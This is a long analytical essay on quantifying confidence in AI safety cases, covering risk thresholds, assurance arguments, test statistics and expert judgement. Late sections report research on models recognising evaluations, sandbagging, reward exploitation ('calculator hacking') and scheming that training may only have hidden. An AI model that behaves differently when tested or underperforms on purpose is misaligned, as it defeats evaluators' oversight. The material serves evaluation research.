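A safety argument can produce a very small risk and still be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability also has to include the possibility of a flaw:

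P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

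Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also estimate from hospital studies that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

Their main test case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It did turn out to have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and nobody would be alive to notice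 if it hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed any danger, though the physicists could not have known that in advance.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a later machine, the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist who had studied its safety spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that this estimate was wrong must have been far greater.

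The effect is just as large with figures that might appear in an AI safety case. Suppose a reviewer has 95% confidence in an argument that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million, and thinks the risk would be 1% if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is:

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

That is about 5 in 10,000, or 500 times the calculated risk. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same formula for safety cases.

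The formula also shows which improvements are worth making. If the developer refined the calculation until it gave a risk of one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about 5 in 10,000. Raising confidence in the argument from 95% to 99% would cut the overall risk to about 1 in 10,000. A backup safeguard that reduced the risk under a faulty argument from 1% to 0.1% would cut it to about 5 in 100,000. A developer with a very low risk estimate therefore has much better reason to look for evidence that the argument could be wrong than to lower the estimate further.

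One objection is that an error might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. Another objection is that no argument is certain, so some doubt will always remain. They agree, but say that independent arguments can reduce that doubt. For example, any tiny black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be dangerous only if two arguments both failed. Physicists argued that such black holes would decay almost at once, and that if they were stable and could quickly consume the Earth, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

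Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nothing connects a pencil to such a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers a similar objection and rejects it for AI because the probabilities of disaster that people have suggested are far from tiny.

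### Numerical limits on risk

Reviewers can also estimate the risk itself and compare it with a limit. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to harm, then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

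AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this approach doesn't measure the risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

Several proposals would set numerical limits for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sorts likelihoods into bands that each span a factor of ten, then combines them with the severity of the harm to give a risk level from 0 to 9. A reviewer who can't decide between 2% and 5% can still choose the band from 1% to 10%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits under uncertainty.

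*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would require developers to show that their models stay within such limits, and would set stricter limits for developers who analyse fewer types of harm. This is a graded way to handle missing evidence, because a developer who leaves out a type of harm can still submit a case but has to show a lower risk from the harms it did analyse.

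### From test scores to estimates of harm

To compare a model with a numerical limit, someone has to convert its test results into expected harm. Murray and colleagues attempted this for nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms without help from AI, they estimated 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. The expected damage is therefore roughly $102 million a year.

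Murray and colleagues then estimated how each factor would change as AI solved harder tasks on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and BountyBench. This required thousands of estimates, so they had a language model play several experts. They then ran simulations that gave each factor a range of values. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely loss was $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With AI that could solve every task, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The nine human experts who studied the same attack expected much larger increases. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

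*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses a similar multiplication to convert a model's failure rate into a company's expected legal liability. It presents the calculation as a way to make hidden assumptions explicit and does not propose a universal conversion from test scores to harm.

Top scores on Cybench, one set of challenges that Murray and colleagues used, are already close to the maximum. The best model they considered solved 55% of it, and by July 2026 the top score was about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Anterola, Ball and colleagues relied instead on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

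Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. They compared this with $1 billion, a figure in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's AI safety law. To stay below that, a developer would have to restrict access enough to cut exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and the study's estimate is a yearly total.

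Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and they left out the help that AI gives to defenders, but some of their conclusions are more robust than others. About 73% of the added harm came from common, low-skill crimes such as phishing, where they think AI defences are most advanced. When they assumed that those defences cancelled all of that harm, $18.25 billion remained. Under this model, public access therefore exceeds the limit by a wide margin, even if the exact figure is badly wrong. Whether access for vetted customers would stay within the limit depends much more on the guesses, so the estimate is less useful for that decision.

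Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical limit, and they identified the measurements needed first. They proposed a yes-or-no test, rather than the dollar estimate, as the trigger for stronger cyber safeguards. A model meets the test once it completes the whole simulated attack at a rate clearly above zero. They argued that this test would be harder to dispute than any particular percentage.

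## The case for a minimum requirement first and degrees of confidence after

The main argument for a combined standard is that a single confidence figure can hide a gap that ought to stop a release.

### How a total hides a gap

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, looked for such failures in twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. The two NASA researchers changed the inputs in the methods' own worked examples and checked whether the results were still plausible. They found implausible results for nine methods. The other three had no usable worked example.

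One of their examples has 21 hazards, with evidence that engineers have dealt with each. The method scores the evidence for each hazard and averages the scores, which gives 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the software that checked one of the proofs, so the proof was not evidence that its hazard had been dealt with. They cut that hazard's score from 0.8 to 0.05, but the overall score fell only to 0.765, and the case still passed. It also passed, with 0.777, when operating records showed one hazard occurring far more often than the limit allowed.

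They merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The 0.079 seems to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain. Dividing by three gives 0.555. Even so, the score shouldn't depend on how engineers count hazards. Weighting each hazard by its share of the risk would fix this, but the score would still hide the weak hazard.

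Another method uses a Bayesian network to assess the claim that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, the network gives 89.460% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, meaning the reviewer is almost sure that the engineers missed a hazard, confidence in safety fell only to 86.404%. These results imply that, in the network, an incomplete list is a problem only 4% of the time, so even total doubt about the list lowers confidence in safety by less than four percentage points. A reviewer who saw only the final figure could not tell that confidence in the list was so low.

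Methods that multiply confidence instead of averaging it can score one serious gap the same as many small doubts. In one such method, an assessor who is certain about 19 hazards but has very low confidence about the twentieth ends up with very low confidence that the system is safe. An assessor with high confidence or better about all 20 gets the same result. The first system needs an investigation and the second may need only slightly better evidence, but a cut-off applied to the total would treat them alike.

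The developers of this last method did test it, on 31 students. Its results differed from the students' judgements about as much as those judgements changed when the students repeated an assessment. That is encouraging, but the developers had used the same answers to set the method's parameters. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on any of these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy until there is strong evidence that the results are trustworthy.

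### Checking the argument before scoring it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suspect that the methods went wrong because their designers used one number both to decide whether an argument holds together and to measure how strongly the evidence supports it. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first decide whether the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters, and only then assign probabilities.

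Soundness is a yes-or-no judgement with two parts. The first is that the reasoning must guarantee a claim is true if all its subclaims are true. If the subclaims only suggest the conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby assume that a subclaim is missing or the reasoning is wrong. In the cyber case, a side-claim has to establish that conventional and novel attacks together cover every kind of attack. A developer who left out novel attacks would fail this part, even if the model did very badly on the hacking challenges.

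The other part of soundness concerns the evidence, which enters the argument in two stages. The developer first states what someone measured, such as "the model failed 38 of 40 challenges", and then what the result means, such as "the model cannot help a novice attack a power grid". Many mistakes happen in moving from the first to the second. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended adding armour where the returning planes had fewer holes, because planes hit in those places were less likely to return.

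In the search for defeaters, anyone can attach an objection to any part of the argument. Until someone resolves it, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one. The developer can refute the objection, remove its cause, or accept it as a residual doubt if the risk from being wrong about it is below a threshold. Some doubts are trivial even in large numbers, such as a code checker's warnings about style. Others are tolerable only in small numbers. For example, it might be acceptable for a person to check ten questions about the code by hand because automated analysis can't settle them, but not 100.

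A safety case can therefore pass the yes-or-no stage with some evidence missing. A developer could probably record the gap as a residual doubt if it had lost the results of one challenge out of 40, but it could not do so if it had no results at all on exploiting vulnerabilities.

### Indefeasible but not certain

A case that passes both stages is meant to be indefeasible, which means that no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby say such a case is still not certain, for two reasons. The world is partly unpredictable, so nobody can say, for example, exactly how many sensors will fail on a flight. People can also be wrong about whether their evidence is conclusive. More money and effort can reduce both kinds of uncertainty but never remove them.

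Suppose engineers design an aircraft system to survive two faults because they have good reason to expect no more than two on any flight. A third fault is possible, but they have already considered and accepted that risk. Being reminded of it gives them no reason to change their decision, though discovering a design flaw that nobody had considered would.

The standard is harder to meet for AI than this example suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote the 2024 paper mainly about traditional systems such as flight controls, and they require near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody has that for a large language model, so if reviewers applied the requirement literally, every frontier AI safety case would fail at the first stage and never reach the graded one.

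Bloomfield also co-wrote *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which applies Assurance 2.0 to AI and looks for a workable alternative. Under its approach, developers can rely on simplified models of a system that are "true enough" for the decision, and decision-makers should write down what they do not understand about the system and whether that matters. The researchers devised ways to test a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

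### Why the minimum makes later tests worth more

Aviation also offers a statistical argument for requiring a minimum first. Failures that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely should happen no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why testing alone cannot show that a system meets this limit. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for as long again without a failure. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years.

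Engineers get around this by gathering evidence about the system during development, before they test it. If their design and checking of the software make them 95% confident that it has no critical faults, a period of testing without failures lets them expect about ten times that period without a critical failure. They can then begin with a few aircraft and a few months of flying, and become confident about longer periods as experience accumulates. Evidence from development thus makes each later test more informative, but Feakins and colleagues found this kind of evidence largely missing from AI safety cases.

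In the final, graded stage of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby use confidence figures to compare arguments, find weak parts and decide where more effort is worthwhile. They stress that the absolute values mean little. A regulator who released models above 95% confidence and refused those below it would be putting more weight on the figures than Bloomfield and Rushby do.

### Does the reply work?

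In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby answer both NASA examples. They concede that one weak subclaim among many barely affects most calculations, including their own, but argue that such a case should never reach the calculation stage. A reviewer would not accept that a hazard is under control on evidence scored at 0.05, so the claim above that subclaim would have no support and the review would stop until someone corrected the case.

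The incomplete hazard list would fail for the same reason. Even if a reviewer carried on, their method multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the list. If the rest deserves 90% confidence, the overall figure is 89.9% with a list that deserves 99.9%, 76.5% with one that deserves 85%, and 0.09% with one that deserves 0.1%. The 0.09% measures how far the argument justifies the claim, not the probability that the system is safe, since a system can be safe even if its engineers missed a hazard. Still, a figure of 0.09% would stop a release, while 86% might not.

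This resolves the extreme examples, because 0.05 and 0.1% would fail any sensible test. The harder cases are in the middle, where a reviewer has to decide how much evidence makes a claim acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, say that an argument is sound only if each piece of evidence crosses "some threshold for credibility". The yes-or-no stage therefore has its own threshold, but they do not give it a value. They advise against making any numerical measure a rigid criterion, and recommend trying out representative numbers to inform a mostly qualitative judgement.

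The level of the threshold matters a great deal. Suppose a reviewer has 95% confidence that engineers have dealt with each of 20 hazards and 55% confidence about one more. If the threshold is 50%, the case is sound, and the average confidence of 93% hides the less certain hazard almost as well as in the NASA example. If the threshold is 80%, the case fails. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the probabilities to expose claims that pass but are weaker than the rest. That works if reviewers look at the figure for each claim, so a developer should publish the lowest figure next to the overall one.

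Developers can also lower the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a developer does this and supplies less evidence, the case remains sound but deserves less confidence. They intend this as a way to save money on less critical systems, but a company in a hurry could do the same for a dangerous one. To guard against this, someone other than the developer could set the threshold before the results come in.

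Even with a hidden threshold, the combined standard differs from a graded one because it applies its threshold to each necessary claim separately. This prevents strong evidence for one claim from making up for weak evidence for another, which can happen under a graded standard because the reviewer can compare only the total with a cut-off.

Yes-or-no checks can also fail when the questions are wrong. One method that Graydon and Holloway examined scores a record of hazards partly on whether different people wrote and verified it and whether there is information on their competence. They imagined two engineers, both known to be hopelessly incompetent, who work independently and whose training attendance is on file. Every answer is yes, since a record of incompetence is information on competence, so the method gives very high confidence in their work.

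### Requirements that rise with the hazard

Other fields have combined fixed requirements with matters of degree for decades. Courts, for example, can ask whether a party has produced enough evidence to be heard before they ask whether it is persuasive. Safety engineers use integrity levels, which set stricter requirements for more dangerous equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby cite three standards that work this way:

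| Standard | Equipment | Levels, strictest first |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | A to E |
| IEC 61508 | Programmable industrial safety systems | 4 to 1 |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | D to A |

Under the aircraft standard, the most critical software (level A) has to meet 71 objectives, while software whose failure would have only minor effects (level D) has to meet 26. Developers at levels A to C must write detailed low-level requirements as well as high-level ones, so a reviewer can follow the reasoning in smaller steps from what the aircraft needs to what the code does. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

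The industrial standard sets an emergency system's level by how often it may fail when needed. A level 1 system may fail between one in 10 and one in 100 times, and a level 4 system between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Car makers choose a level based on how severe an injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and whether a driver could keep control.

Integrity levels reverse the order of the combined standard. Engineers first grade the hazard, and the grade determines which pass-or-fail requirements the developer must meet. This reduces the burden of a strict rule on low-risk products. It also gives a reviewer a reason for setting the threshold at a particular level.

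The approach has two weaknesses for AI. First, a developer may learn how dangerous a model is only from the tests, so without them nobody knows which list applies. The cautious solution is to assume the highest level until evidence supports a lower one. Second, adding requirements does not necessarily increase safety. Bloomfield and Rushby want to measure confidence partly because they would like some basis for believing that the extra cost of a stricter case delivers greater confidence.

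### The auditor's rule

Financial auditors have a rule for evidence they cannot obtain. International Standard on Auditing 705 tells them to ask two questions about the possible effect on a company's accounts. An effect is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. It is pervasive if it could reach beyond particular items, or if those items could make up a substantial part of the whole. The answers determine what the auditor may say:

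| What the auditor finds | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |
| Enough evidence, and the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |

An auditor who gives a qualified opinion approves the accounts "except for" the matter in question, while one who issues a disclaimer gives no opinion. An auditor who couldn't check the stock in one warehouse might give a qualified opinion, but would issue a disclaimer if a fire had destroyed most of the company's records.

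Suppose an outside evaluator applied this rule to the cyber safety case. The developer has good evidence that the model doesn't help novices break into company networks, but no results for attacks on the control systems of power stations and waterworks. The gap is material, because a successful attack could cut off a city's water. It isn't pervasive if the tests on company networks remain valid and attacks on control systems are a small part of the risk. The evaluator would give a qualified opinion, saying that the evidence supports the claim except for attacks on industrial control systems. The developer could then run the missing tests, or block the model from helping with these attacks and show that the block works.

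Suppose the evaluator discovers that the model recognised the challenges as tests and may have failed them on purpose. This undermines every score in the case, so the evaluator would disclaim an opinion rather than give an adverse one, because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. An adverse opinion would be appropriate if the model had instead captured flags in every scenario that the developer had said was beyond it.

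The auditing standard also covers companies that withhold evidence. The auditor must ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor takes the matter to the people who oversee the company and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the possible effect on the financial statements is both material and pervasive, the auditor resigns where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. An AI evaluator could follow the same steps if a developer refused access to test transcripts.

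The great advantage of a qualified opinion over a lower confidence figure is that it identifies the gap in the evidence. Someone who read only a weighted sum would see a slightly lower total and not know why.

An investor who reads a qualified opinion on a company's accounts can pay less for the shares or refuse to buy them, but people who depend on a water supply cannot opt out of the risk from a model that someone else has released. A gap that affects only one part of a safety case can also involve the worst harm the case covers. An evaluator who borrowed the auditor's rule would therefore have to treat a gap as pervasive whenever the possible harm was catastrophic, even if the rest of the evidence was sound.

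## Can confidence in AI safety claims be calibrated?

Confidence is easiest to calibrate when a claim is about how often something happens and someone can count the cases. Weather forecasters, for example, can check their confidence figures against the next day's weather. But a reviewer who is 95% confident that a model won't help anyone attack a power grid may never learn whether that figure was justified.

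### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a formula that statisticians call the rule of three:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A reviewer can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, as long as the trials represent real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Lower limits need many more trials:

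| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Most of the sets are big enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none can rule out 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

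The rule of three requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure to show that a system meets the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a stricter limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that the expected wait for one failure would be 1.14 million years when testing a single copy of such a system. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still be 114 years.

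Engineers can start from a strong belief that the system is good, but they have to justify it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example in which engineers test a program for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours before failing. To reach that conclusion, they essentially have to believe it before the test begins.

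A developer's record of safe releases gives only limited confidence in its next model. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if it has succeeded in all n of its previous uses and the reviewer began with no opinion about it. By this formula, a company that had released ten safe models would have a 92% chance of the eleventh being safe. This assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

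Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment mattered more than the number of trials. They also clarified that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. Some readers had thought their earlier work set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. AI developers face similar doubts about their tests, since they can often run thousands of trials easily but may not know what the trials measure.

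### Counting the right trials

Test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives the standard correction for this correlation. If each group has 25 related prompts and the correlation within groups is 0.1, a set of 520 prompts contains about as much information as 153 independent ones. The correction raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

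The same problem arises when an expert attacks a model interactively. Someone who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has run only one trial, though that trial can provide strong evidence. Suppose the attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio in favour of the model being acceptable is 9. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the attack would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio falls to 1.5 and a failed attack is weak evidence.

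To estimate the first of these rates, evaluators have to try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. This test, called a positive control, is also a good check for weak elicitation. If poor prompts or missing tools keep evaluators from drawing out an ability they know is there, their failure to find it in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

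Deployment may also differ from testing. Kaur compared the prompts in two test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The sets may still be useful for studying misuse, since attackers may write prompts more like those in the tests. But a developer needs evidence connecting the tests to real use, because without it a clean test result puts no upper limit on the failure rate after release.

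Developers can fix the failures they find, which leaves the kinds they haven't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to put an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. With ordinary formulas, a developer who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good is more likely to be misled by a lucky result. The paper's method allows for this, so the limit remains valid whenever the developer stops.

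In a test on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A developer might tolerate a 10% chance for ordinary coding mistakes, but it is far too high if an unseen failure could be catastrophic. The method can also correct for differences between test tasks and real ones, but only if the developer knows how much more or less common each task will be after release. That is hard to know for a model that people will use in new ways.

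### Predictions that someone checked

OpenAI has tested whether it can predict how often its models will misbehave. Before releasing a new model, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the new one write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

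They made 60 such predictions across three models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a kind of misbehaviour in which a model exploits the way it earns rewards in training. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

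For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by at least half. Most of the large errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in how the model's tools worked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

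Reviewers can use a record like this to adjust a developer's predictions. If a developer predicts one failure in 100,000 replies and has previously been wrong by a factor of 21, a cautious reviewer can plan for about one in 4,800. The record covers only misbehaviour the grader can detect, since anything the grader misses is absent from both the predicted and the observed rates. It also covers only behaviour common enough to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations, which would rarely include an attempt to attack a power grid.

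### When the model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 12 models could distinguish tests from use by asking them where 746 transcripts came from, some from safety tests and others from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

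Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed such remarks in the written reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. These results are compatible, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour.

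Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation, but nobody knows how often it recognised the test without mentioning it. The paper also discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They found that training against scheming reduced the covert behaviour they observed but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

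More trials cannot fix this. In the earlier invented example, 10% of models are dangerous. Suppose one in five of those, or 2% of all models, recognises every test and behaves well in it. Enough clean trials would eventually rule out the other dangerous models, but 2 of every 92 remaining models would still be dangerous. The reviewer's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous could therefore never fall below about 2.2%. To reduce it further, the reviewer would need a different kind of evidence, such as tests that models can't distinguish from real use. OpenAI's simulated conversations come closer to this, since models seemed to suspect a test much less often in them than in traditional evaluations.

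Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes a model look less capable than it is. A model might also score too high by exploiting its knowledge that a task is a test, or behave worse than it would in reality because it thinks a simulated action has no consequences. A reviewer therefore can't correct the scores by assuming that the error always goes in one direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

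### Tests that the model outgrew

An inability argument also needs tests hard enough to show the limit of a model's abilities. In a preliminary evaluation published in June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to provide a quick upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR concluded that the tasks could not provide that limit. To set a limit by testing alone, METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks.

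METR relied instead on the trend in AI abilities, what it knew about earlier models and a little further information from Anthropic. The results were consistent with Mythos 5 being roughly on trend, and Anthropic's information supported this. METR also saw the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. It judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks, and said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

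This graded judgement is reasonable, but it rests on a different kind of evidence from a failed test. A trend predicts what a typical new model can do, while a safety case has to cover the possibility that this model is unusual. METR also gave no probability, so even later learning exactly what Mythos 5 could do would not show how well calibrated "likely" had been.

### Asking experts

When tests can't settle a claim, reviewers turn to expert judgement, but checking an expert's calibration also takes many cases. An expert who gives 90% confidence to 20 claims but is right only 75% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of getting at least 18 right and looking well calibrated. Higher confidence takes more cases to check. By the rule of three, an expert would have to make about 430 independent claims without a mistake to justify the 99.3% confidence that Barrett and colleagues needed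 for each part of their example. There are far too few frontier models to provide 430 comparable cases, and for many claims about catastrophe, nobody will ever learn whether they were true.

Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing the experts with language models. Their proposal adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and then revise them after seeing one another's reasoning. Outsiders could rerun a panel of models and read how it reached its estimates, which they usually can't do with human experts. Barrett and colleagues present the idea as worth further investigation, but still find it challenging to put numbers on confidence.

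A repeatable estimate can still be inaccurate. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds. For example, the simulated experts that Murray and colleagues used disagreed sharply with human experts about ransomware. A fairer test would have a panel of simulated experts predict something a developer can soon measure, such as the misbehaviour rates that OpenAI checked.

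Professionals who write and review safety cases mostly avoid numerical methods for assessing confidence in them. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of these practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). The interviewees averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, in industries including cars, aviation and nuclear power. All 19 relied on some form of review, 12 had searched for defeaters and nine had used checklists. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only one had a positive opinion.

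Some doubted that the methods worked, and pointed out that a number with no basis could be worse than none because people would trust it. One imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident a system wouldn't hurt anyone, then having to explain where that number came from. Others objected to the work involved, since a large industrial case can have around 500 parts and one method based on Bayesian networks needs two numbers for each.

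The interviews are better evidence of what practitioners trust than of what works. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, and only two of the 19 had used a numerical method on a real system. One of the two liked it and had found that experts gave more useful estimates when they reacted to a starting figure, even an arbitrary one. The other gave no clear opinion.

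Qualitative methods also have calibration problems. One interviewee's company found about 25 new problems when it first searched its safety cases for defeaters, even though it had been writing such cases for each release. People had evidently been too confident in the earlier cases. Interviewees also complained that nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters, so a reviewer who has found none for a week cannot say how confident to be.

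### What a probability leaves out

A reviewer might give a 50% probability to a coin landing heads after watching it land heads in half of 1,000 tosses, and also give 50% to a claim about novel cyberattacks because they have no idea whether it is true. One new piece of evidence could completely change the second estimate, but not the first.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object to numerical confidence on these grounds. A number does not show how someone arrived at it, and that information disappears when a reviewer combines it with others. They propose that reviewers assess the strength of the knowledge behind each claim instead. Knowledge is strong if it meets four conditions:

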